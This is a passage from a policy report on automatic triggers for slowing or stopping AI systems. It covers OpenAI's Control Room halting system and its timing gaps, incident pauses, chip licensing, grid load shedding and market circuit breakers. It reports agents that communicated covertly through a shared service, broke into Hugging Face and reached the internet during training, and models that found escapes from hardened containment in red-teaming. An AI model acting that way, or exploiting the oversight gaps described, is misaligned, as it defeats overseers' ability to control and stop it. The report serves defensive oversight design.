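Two other proposals from 2026 do not require measuring harm. One would slow an AI system that operates faster than its overseers can keep up with, and the other would cut the power whenever people fail to renew their permission.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an AI agent that writes software inside an AI company. They built their picture of the company from public documents, so it does not describe any particular firm. One of the hazards they identified is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Three requirements follow from it:

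1. For any action that matters to safety, the overseers must be able to detect and intervene faster than the agent acts.
2. If they fall behind, the company must detect the gap and either throttle the agent or hold back its output until they catch up.
3. If harm has already resulted, the company must halt the agent, audit what it did without adequate oversight, repair the harm, and change the design before restarting it.

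The number of unchecked actions is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the delay before review. Carlucci and colleagues put this delay at about 30 minutes, based on OpenAI's published account. An agent that acted every ten seconds (an illustrative rate) would take 180 actions in that time. To limit unchecked actions to ten, a company would have to slow the agent to one action every three minutes or cut the delay to 100 seconds. OpenAI's newer system for halting output within 35 seconds does not shorten the delay before review, because the 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene.

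Throttling an agent would not help for long if cases arrived faster than people could review them. The queue and the delay would keep growing, and the agent would have to go slower and slower. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reviewed roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week.

This is the most practical trigger among these proposals because a company can measure both speeds continuously, and nobody has to establish attribution or count damage. However, it detects only poor supervision, which is just one route to a catastrophe, and it relies on measurements taken by the company being restrained. It is also unclear who would apply the throttle. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks name someone who may expand a model's deployment inside a company, but nobody who may reduce it.

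Rosenfeld (2026) wants to take the decision away from both companies and governments. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, a September essay, calls for simple mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, on the power supply of every large data center, internet provider, mobile carrier and major network hub. The breakers would cut power worldwide at the same moment every week, except at sites where a human operator had overridden the breaker within the previous three hours.

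These breakers are dead-man switches, so a sign of catastrophe would not trip them. Rosenfeld argues that AI companies in an international race will not stop themselves, and that the breakers would not require them to slow development. An AI system that knew about the breakers might also hesitate to eliminate the people who keep its power on.

A weekly cycle is slow and would often cut power by mistake. If a catastrophe at a random moment left no one to override the breakers, the power would stay on for three and a half days on average, and up to a week. With 10,000 sites, and operators who each forget once in 10,000 weeks, one site would lose power by accident every week on average. A shorter cycle would reduce the wait but give operators more chances to forget. Nitzberg's idea is to send every chip a signal each minute. No person could approve a signal every minute for years, so a machine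 would have to send it, and the signal would no longer show that anyone was there.

The proposal doesn't really remove the decision from industry and government either, because they employ most of the operators. A company could instruct its staff to override the breaker every week. An operator who refused would cut power to only one site, leaving AI running at the others, and someone would have to call for a worldwide refusal. The breakers would cut the power without anyone deciding to only if the operators were dead, incapacitated or unable to reach them. Rosenfeld concedes that people might not foresee an emergency or follow the procedure in one, and that an AI system might build machines to restore the power. Cutting the power would also take down the internet for everyone, so Rosenfeld wants older broadcasting systems kept in working order.

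### Choosing an indicator

None of these proposals supplies an outside indicator that an automatic rule could use without changes. But their weaknesses, along with Carlucci and colleagues' list of ways oversight can fail, suggest what a good indicator would need.

- **Speed.** The indicator has to change, and the figure has to arrive, while a response can still prevent some of the harm.
- **A clear link to AI.** A measurement can be accurate and still track something that is only correlated with the problem. Insurers call the resulting gap basis risk.
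- **Difficulty of distortion.** Someone who wants to set off the response, or prevent it, should not be able to fake the figure or move it briefly.
- **A known normal range.** Without one, nobody can choose a threshold that ordinary bad days will not cross. Carlucci and colleagues warn that after a false positive people become less likely to order a justified stop, or to obey one.
- **An independent measurer.** The AI system and its developer should have no influence over the measurement.

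The institute's seven warning signs score well on their link to AI but poorly on independence. Outside signals tend to score the other way round, as the three scored below show.

*The report's own assessment*

| Signal | Speed | Link to AI | Hard to distort | Known normal range | Independent measurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Poor: counts take days to months | Poor without an investigation | Fair: hard to invent, easy to report late | Good where registration is complete | Fair: governments count, and may have an interest in the result |
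| Grid failures | Good: frequency changes within seconds | Poor: storms and equipment faults have the same effect | Fair: many meters expose a false reading, but an attacker can cause a real disturbance | Good: operators keep frequency in a narrow band | Good: grid operators and others can measure it |
| Market crashes | Good while exchanges are open | Poor: prices fall for many reasons | Poor: false news or large trades can move prices | Fair: long records exist, but large falls also happen without a catastrophe | Good: exchanges publish prices |

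Grid failures score best, but all three signals score poorly on the link to AI. A more specific indicator would score better on that link but would be slower. For example, a count of deaths that coroners had attributed to an AI system would be clearly linked to AI but would arrive months late.

Requiring two signals at once prevents fewer false alarms if the same event can trigger both. Suppose the grid signal and the market signal each produce a false positive on one day in 1,000. If these were independent, they would coincide on one day in a million. But a war or a large earthquake can black out a region and frighten investors on the same day. If such events caused one in ten of the grid signal's false positives, the two signals' false positives would coincide on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

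A better rule would pair an outside signal with a sign of AI activity that someone other than the developer can observe, such as unexplained traffic leaving a data center as the grid fails. A rule that can be triggered without any sign of AI involvement is easier to justify when the restriction is mild. Slowing chatbots for an hour would do little harm if a storm turned out to have caused the outage, but shutting down the AI systems that hospitals rely on could make the storm's effects worse.

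## How an AI service can be slowed or stopped

Restrictions on an AI service range from capping the number of requests per customer to cutting the power to a data center. The best-documented means of stopping a model is Control Room, the system OpenAI announced in November 2026 for halting its research models.

### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run a model. These include evaluations, data processing and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a stop works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under study. If it finds a possible problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next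 requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

The machines stay on and other jobs continue. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the engine relies on a cache, a temporary store of permissions, instead of checking with Control Room at every request. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. For now, an agent that acted once a second, for example, could take 35 more actions after the order.

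If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. A laboratory can tolerate this because a fault only delays research. The design would be harder to justify for a public service, where the same fault would cut off every customer at once. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralized system, from which the company can already withdraw a model in an emergency.

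All the signals that lead to a halt come from monitoring the models. OpenAI says its automated investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a power grid failed or deaths rose in some city, Control Room would do nothing unless a person stepped in.

An engineer could fairly easily connect a control that stops individual jobs to an outside signal, since the control needs only a list of jobs to stop. Choosing the list would be harder. It would contain a single job if investigators had traced the harm to that job, but otherwise the rule would have to stop every job, and the public services would still be running.

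### From alert to stop

In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out the company's "end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeated this aim in a September 2 letter to House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. At that time, people still decided whether to stop an activity. Automated alerts paged researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive.

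OpenAI also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. An hour could therefore pass before anyone ordered a stop, and the 35-second halt would take up about one percent of the total time. Automating the decision would save far more time than speeding up the halt.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff must stop the activity by default when they don't know what is happening. An outside-signal rule could usefully have the same default. A company might restrict its system when the indicator crossed the threshold unless someone showed within half an hour that AI was not involved. The company would not have to wait to find out whether AI was responsible, but there would be more false positives.

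Automatic stops can also fail. On September 20, an agent in a training run contacted a chatbot on the public internet. Stan reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes later and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most severe alerts, the response took five times as long as the August rule allowed. A better indicator would not have helped, because detection had worked and a staff member knew about the alert.

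OpenAI has since adopted the rule described by 日本時事新聞, which stops training automatically if a model reaches the internet. Only regular tests can show whether such a rule will work when needed. Two days before the September failure, Governor Newsom of California ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

### Two pauses and how they ended

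After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this pause on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

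Jobs had to meet new conditions before they resumed. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and added network controls meant to keep one security failure from opening a path to the internet. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. Monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. Safety research had priority in moving to the new environments.

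After the automatic stop failed on September 20, there was a second pause, which Stan reports covered all training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration.

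OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program) and new routes to the internet, which suggests that restarting training based only on engineers' confidence in the design would have been premature.

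Before an earlier restart, OpenAI's staff had fixed the visible damage without finding the cause. On July 4, heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, but the people in charge of the response did not realize that the agents had been using the service to communicate. By July 8 the agents were communicating again, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. A reset that depended only on an outside indicator returning to normal would risk the same mistake, because grid frequency can recover while the system that disturbed it is still running.

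Small stops are easier to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved unexpectedly during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. The new monitor can pause a single session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, provided the user can recognize it.

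In both large pauses, OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. In August, it said it was writing clearer rules about who could stop a run or approve its restart. Outsiders would have had trouble predicting from the August announcement when the largest run would resume, because OpenAI was waiting for "more evidence of alignment" and gave no number.

### From rate limits to power cuts

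*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper on dangers that developers discover only after releasing a model, discusses a range of restrictions, up to emergency shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues organize such measures by "intervention level," from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and communications that let it act. Each level has one or more owners with technical control, who may not be the model's developer. Action at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

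The table applies these levels to seven restrictions, ordered roughly from mildest to most severe. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's, and the other speeds are estimates based on how such services usually work.

| Restriction | Who controls it | Level | Speed | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Service provider | Software | Seconds to minutes | Customers' automated work slows down or fails |
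| Less computing power per request | Service provider | Software | Seconds to minutes, for new requests | Answers to hard questions get worse |
| No tools or internet access | Service provider, or the company running the agent | Software or network | Seconds to minutes | Agents that search, write code or operate other systems |
| Fallback to an older model | Service provider | Software | Seconds if the older model is already running, otherwise minutes to hours | Products that need the newer model's abilities |
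| Suspended accounts | Service provider | Software | Seconds to minutes after someone identifies the accounts | The account holders' legitimate work |
| Stopped inference | Service provider or its cloud company | Software or infrastructure | Up to 35 seconds after an order on OpenAI's research systems | Everything that relies on the model |
| Power cut | Data center operator or electricity company | Infrastructure | Seconds, if backup power is also cut | Every other service in the building |

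A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make in a given time. It helps against harm that requires volume, such as fraudulent messages sent to millions of people, but it would not stop a single dangerous answer. Companies already ration access for commercial reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A freeze on sign-ups is milder than a rate limit because it does not restrict existing customers.

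Reducing the computing power per request mostly means limiting how long a model can reason before it answers or acts. Most customers would barely notice, because simple requests need little reasoning. The July incident gives some evidence that the limit could matter for safety. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more. This does not prove that a limit would have prevented the break-in, because the agents had also been able to share their discoveries and were working on tasks that may have had no solution.

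Taking away tools makes an agent more like a chatbot, which can still give harmful advice but can't carry it out. Before removing tools altogether, a company might switch to a more restrictive harness, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in its July evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

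Falling back to an older model works well only if that model is ready to use. If the provider had deleted it or kept too few chips available for it, the fallback would amount to a partial shutdown. The provider could reuse the newer model's chips, but loading the older model onto thousands of them would take time. Customers would also need to have tested their products with the older model beforehand.

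Account suspensions are hard to rank by severity because they cut off one customer completely and leave everyone else unaffected. They suit a case in which one person is misusing a commercial service. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast this case with an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Stopping the escaped agent may require different owners to take several broader measures at once.

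Stopping inference or cutting the power may not fully stop an AI service. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run in data centers around the world that are built to avoid a single point of failure, and that the developer may not control all of them. If one site shuts down, the others may automatically take over its customers' requests. This is useful when a storm causes an outage, but in an AI emergency it would keep the system running unless someone stopped every site.

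Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. An outside indicator can't identify that measure, because a drop in grid frequency, for example, doesn't show which account or tool is involved. A trigger rule could instead slow agents down first, remove their tools if the indicator had not recovered after ten minutes, and stop inference if the indicator was still getting worse after an hour. This would limit the harm from false positives, but it would give a fast-moving system an extra hour before inference stopped.

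### Chips that need a renewed license

In 2024, researchers at RAND described offline licensing, a less crude way to act on hardware than cutting the power. A chip would work only while it held a valid license, a digitally signed file that expires. The chip would check the signature itself, so it would not need a constant internet connection. The researchers were mainly interested in export controls, since a smuggled chip would become useless once its license expired. The mechanism could also serve as a kind of dead-man switch in an emergency, because chips would stop working after the issuer stopped renewing their licenses.

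How quickly the chips stopped would depend on how long their licenses lasted. With 30-day licenses that expired on evenly spread dates, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the issuer stopped renewing. With one-hour licenses, all the chips would stop within an hour, but a technical fault that prevented renewals would stop them just as quickly. The issuer would also become an attractive target for anyone who wanted to disable a country's data centers. Because each license covers a chip rather than a particular model, letting it lapse would also stop any other work running on that chip.

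The idea was still a proposal in 2026. Nitzberg's one-minute signal is a faster version of it. Feldgoise and colleagues say operators could potentially disconnect individual chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should not have built-in kill switches because hackers could exploit them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that year, would require exported chips to verify their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips but would not turn them off.

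Even if chipmakers adopted licensing, they would probably start with new chips. Older chips would keep working without licenses unless the makers could add a license check later, so for some years an AI system could run on hardware that no license issuer could stop.

### Open models and commands already sent

Once a developer has published a model's weights, changes to its own service don't affect the copies people have downloaded. They can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't suspend accounts or stop inference. Constantin reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require that a general-purpose model be restricted, withdrawn from the EU market or recalled. Such an order could end official downloads of an openly released model, but existing copies would keep working. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model for their customers,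 and operators could cut off computers known to be running it, but somebody would have to find the remaining copies one by one.

This limit affects the milder restrictions too. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the July incident. If a trigger rule moved every customer of a commercial service to a model weaker than the best open one, a criminal could switch to the open model, while hospitals and schools would get worse answers. The rule would still help if the commercial system itself were malfunctioning, because its agents would lose some of their abilities.

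A stop also comes too late for commands that a model has already sent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that reviews customers' agents and can block a conversation. The review runs while the agent works, so the agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a problem, and a stopped request "does not undo earlier actions." The customer's own software has to stop sending commands, and someone has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A report that a block has been registered does not confirm that the work has stopped. There is also no general way to resume a blocked conversation, so a false positive can leave the customer's task unfinished.

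Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving patient records between databases by copying each batch and then deleting the original. A stop between batches is harmless, but if the agent has been deleting originals before checking the copies, a stop may leave some records in neither database. Industrial control systems often move equipment to a known safe state before switching off. An AI agent would need a similar procedure for each kind of work it does, such as finishing the current batch or restoring a backup, and the software that runs the procedure would have to keep running after the model had stopped.

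## Power grids that disconnect customers automatically

Large power grids have relays that cut off whole districts when the grid's frequency falls too low. Each relay measures the frequency at its own substation and opens a circuit breaker there if it drops below a set value. The relay works without instructions from a control room or a link to other relays. British engineers call this low-frequency demand disconnection, and American engineers call it underfrequency load shedding.

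### Why the frequency falls

The generators in conventional power stations turn in step with one another, and the grid's frequency reflects their speed. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down. If the machines store energy *E* and demand exceeds supply by *P*, the frequency *f* starts to change at the rate

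df/dt = −f × P / 2E

The 2 appears because stored energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1 percent fall in speed releases about 2 percent of the energy.

Cornwall Insight, an energy consultancy, estimated the British grid's inertia on the afternoon of August 9, 2019 at around 180 GVA, or about 180 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. The grid's frequency is normally 50 hertz. With that much stored energy, a sudden shortfall of 1.9 gigawatts would lower the frequency by about a quarter of a hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 48.8 hertz in less than five seconds, too soon for anyone in a control room to find out what had happened.

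Low frequency is dangerous because power stations eventually disconnect to protect their own machinery, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole country. Britain's Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the network, requires generators to stay connected for 20 seconds at frequencies as low as 47 hertz. The relays therefore have to restore the balance before the frequency gets that low. The code's schedule for England and Wales has nine steps:

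| Frequency (hertz) | Demand disconnected at this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 | 5% | 10% |
| 48.7 | 10% | 20% |
| 48.6 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.5 | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.4 | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.2 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.0 | 5% | 55% |
| 47.8 | 5% | 60% |

Each step disconnects customers only if the earlier steps have not stopped the frequency from falling. This limits the number of customers disconnected and avoids cutting so much demand at once that the frequency rises too high.

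### The British blackout of August 9, 2019

Shortly before 5 p.m., lightning struck a transmission line north of London. According to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, the grid then lost 737 megawatts from the Hornsea offshore wind farm, 641 megawatts from the gas-fired power station at Little Barford, and about 500 megawatts from small generators on local networks. The combined loss was almost 1.9 gigawatts. The grid operator held enough reserve to cover the failure of its largest single generator, a 1.2-gigawatt nuclear reactor, according to Current±'s *Batteries and black outs*.

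The small generators went offline because of another automatic trigger, "loss of mains" protection, which disconnects a generator when it appears to have been cut off from the main grid. These generators had not been cut off, so this was a false positive, and it came just as the grid needed their power.

The losses came in stages and reserves made up part of the shortfall, so the frequency fell over a little more than a minute rather than five seconds. At 48.8 hertz the first step of the schedule disconnected about 1 gigawatt, or 5 percent of demand, according to AFRY's *GB load loss on 9 August 2019*. Roughly a million customers lost power, but the other eight steps were not needed. PV Tech's *Blackouts and batteries* reports that the frequency returned to a safe level in 2 minutes 22 seconds and to its usual range in 3 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 11 minutes after a similar incident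 in 2008.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that the relays may have saved the system from complete collapse. They act very rarely. The grid operator, National Grid ESO, called the event "without precedent in the past ten years" in its *Power Cut Statement on Frequency*.

Everyone had power again by 6:30 p.m., but the railways took much longer to recover. Some electric trains on routes into London had shut down because their protective software turned them off when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, not because the relays cut their power. Drivers could restart some of these trains, but others had to wait for a technician and blocked the trains behind them. Ipswich Hospital lost power because of its own protection equipment, but the relays did disconnect the circuit that supplied Newcastle Airport.

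### When data centers disconnect themselves

Data centers also have automatic triggers, which protect their computers from grid disturbances. On July 10, 2024, these triggers removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 data centers were involved.

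The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line disconnected it and then tried three times to reconnect it, as designed. The fault was permanent, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

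Many of the data centers counted the dips, and a typical setting switched the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect the site by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

This was an outside-signal rule with a clear indicator, a threshold, a time limit and a reset. It worked at each site, since the computers kept running. The danger came from many sites applying similar rules to the same signal and leaving the grid at the same time.

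When a grid suddenly loses demand, generators speed up and the frequency rises, the opposite of what happens when it loses a power station. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. POWER Magazine points out that generators already running at their minimum output cannot reduce it further. If the voltage rises far enough, it can trigger protection on other equipment and disconnect still more demand. In 2024 the frequency peaked at only 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC also warned that a large block of demand reconnecting all at once could cause a new imbalance.

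The chain reaction did occur, on a larger scale, on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after another 230-kilovolt line failed in Virginia. PJM, the regional grid operator, had never experienced a larger transfer. Dominion, the local utility, preliminarily traced the fault to badly tightened bolts. About 2,970 megawatts disconnected first, the voltage rose, and roughly a minute later another 1,099 megawatts disconnected. Within about two minutes, Dominion's area had lost more than a fifth of its demand. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz, PJM restored the balance in nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centers, "They should not disconnect from the grid" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, Dominion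 Review Large Load Transfer Event*).

NERC has so far given more advice than orders. Its 2025 review recommended that utilities study how much demand a fault could remove, allow for data centers when setting lines to reconnect automatically, and agree with large customers on how fast they may return. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert at its highest level. Its seven "essential actions" include testing new data centers at voltages 10 percent above and below normal and setting up direct communication with their operators. Utilities had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC could not penalize them for not taking the actions.

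Regulators are preparing binding rules. On July 16, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which ordered NERC to submit standards by the end of the year. The draft would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to the commission in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). These first standards don't specify how large a disturbance a data center must tolerate without disconnecting, but Wharton expects a requirement of that kind in 2027.

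The Virginia events matter for any rule that would stop many AI systems at once. The data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, alone can draw more than 4,200 megawatts. Stopping inference there could remove a large part of that demand within seconds, although idle chips and cooling equipment would still use power. The sudden drop would help the grid if the trigger were low grid frequency, but if the trigger were a death count or a market crash, the grid might be running normally and the drop could start a second emergency. Reducing the load over several minutes would avoid this but leave a dangerous system running in the meantime. The operator could instead stop the model at once and run harmless calculations on the chips while gradually lowering their power use.

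### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has a law for cutting power to data centers in a grid emergency. The law, Senate Bill 6, took effect when Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 20, 2025, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide. It applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state.

The cutoff happens during a "firm load shed," when a power shortage leads ERCOT to order utilities to disconnect customers whose supply is normally guaranteed. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that the law applies to noncritical users that connected after December 31, 2025 and take power at transmission voltage, the high voltage used on long-distance lines. Utilities must prepare procedures for cutting these users off and install any necessary equipment. According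 to the law firm Pillsbury, critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt. The rule also doesn't cover data centers that connected before 2026.

The law's 75-megawatt threshold applies to other provisions. One is a voluntary program, described by Utility Dive, in which users of at least that size can reduce demand or switch to backup generators when asked. Another sets the terms on which large users connect to the grid. Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the state's Public Utility Commission voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft rule on connecting new users of 75 megawatts or more. Lloyd Gosselink's *Now What?* gave July 2026 as the expected date for having the rule in place.

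The Public Utility Commission of Texas has adopted a separate rule for large users that share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study each arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, attach conditions or refuse it. According to Pillsbury, the conditions may include reducing demand when the grid is under stress.

Senate Bill 6 can therefore reduce the computing power available to AI in response to an outside signal, a shortage of electricity. Its purpose is to save power for other customers, and nobody has to show or even suspect that AI caused the shortage. This removes the problem of attribution that makes H.R. 9917 hard to apply quickly.

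The law would be a weak safeguard against AI. It is less automatic than the frequency relays because people at ERCOT decide when to order a load shed. More importantly, it limits the power a data center takes from the grid, not what its computers do. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that ERCOT may order large users with backup generators to reduce their demand or run the generators. A company that chose the generators could keep its AI models at full speed until the fuel ran out. A rule meant to restrict AI would have to cover backup power as well, or act on the software.

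### Which users to spare

British relays disconnect whole circuits, and a circuit may supply a hospital along with several thousand homes. A network company can spare the hospital only by exempting everyone on the circuit or giving the hospital a separate connection. Each exemption also increases the share of the remaining demand that must be disconnected. If circuits carrying 30 percent of demand were exempt, the first step would have to disconnect 7.1 percent of the remaining demand instead of 5 percent, and the full schedule would have to disconnect 86 percent. If more than 40 percent were exempt, the network could not carry out the full schedule.

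AI companies could make finer distinctions, because they can restrict one account without affecting another. A company could list hospitals, ambulance dispatchers and cybersecurity teams in advance and keep their usual service running after a trigger. This would matter most in a disaster, when doctors have more patients and dispatchers have more calls. But many of these users don't buy AI directly from the developer. A hospital may rely on a scheduling program from a small software company whose account with the developer looks like any other business account. The list would have to include such suppliers, and companies would have a reason to claim they belonged on it.

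The Texas exemption for natural gas facilities has a different justification. Gas-fired power stations need fuel, and some of the equipment that delivers it runs on electricity, so cutting power to a gas facility can worsen the shortage. The equivalent for AI would be to exempt the people working to end the emergency. For example, if an attack on the power grid triggered restrictions on commercial AI services, the engineers trying to remove the attackers' software could otherwise lose their best tool.

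Exempting an AI user carries a risk that exempting an electricity customer does not. A hospital's electricity can't malfunction in a way that spreads, but if the emergency comes from a fault in an AI model, the hospital's copy of the model has the same fault. A compromise would be to leave exempt users with an older model or fewer tools, so they could still get help reading scans or analyzing malicious software while the newer model was out of service.

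The British trains show that an exemption can fail because of the user's own software. The trains still had power, but their software shut them down, and some could not restart without a technician. A hospital on a protected list could have the same problem if its software treated slow answers from an AI service as a failure and stopped working. The provider and the hospital would have to rehearse the restriction together to find out whether this would happen.

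### Frequency as an indicator

Frequency is a fast signal and hard to fake, since it is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid and anyone with a suitable meter can check it at a wall socket. But a drop in frequency gives no information about its cause. In 2019 the relays disconnected customers as soon as the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. The grid operator published its interim report a week later, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, published its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) the following January. Disconnection didn't have to wait for these reports, because it helps whether the cause is lightning, a broken turbine or an attack. Restricting AI, however, helps only if AI is part of the cause or if the data centers' electricity is needed elsewhere.

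Frequency is also an insensitive signal on a very large grid. Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the eastern half of North America. Judging by the two Virginia events, a sudden loss of very roughly 16,000 to 21,000 megawatts of generation would lower its frequency by half a hertz, to the 59.5 hertz of the chatbot example. A disaster that removed less generation would not trigger the rule. In Britain, a loss of less than 2,000 megawatts lowered the frequency by 1.2 hertz, so a company would have to choose a different threshold for each grid.

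Frequency also carries considerable basis risk, because it measures the balance between supply and demand, and people can lose power while the two are in balance. A storm that brings down the lines into a city removes the city's demand from the grid, so the frequency may rise slightly while a million people are without power. A count of customers without power would track the harm more closely, and many utilities can produce one within minutes. But an attacker who had broken into the grid might be able to alter that count, because it comes from the utilities' own computers.

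## Stock market trading halts

American stock exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when prices fall 7 percent below the previous day's close. As with the relays on a power grid, the halt begins without anyone having to work out why prices fell. But investors know about the rule and can trade before it takes effect, so the rule can change the prices that trigger it.

### From the 1987 crash to the present rule

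On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, as IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* recounts. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that exchanges should plan halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." In 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400.

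The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a panel of exchanges advised by trading firms, describes how the 1988 thresholds became easier to reach as share prices rose. They equaled falls of 12 and 19 percent when they were set, but the same number of points later became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997. By October 27 of that year, 350 points was only 4.54 percent of the index, and a fall of that size stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Prices kept dropping after trading resumed at 3:06, and the 550-point threshold closed the market for the day at 3:30.

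Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low, and suspected that they were too close together and that the prospect of an early close had added to the selling. The thresholds in an AI rule could also become too low over time. For example, inflation would make the $100 million damage threshold in H.R. 9917 easier to cross every year.

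In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with the first halt at 10 percent. That threshold was too high to trigger a market-wide halt in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny during the crash. The current rule, which regulators approved in 2012, uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies.

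| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

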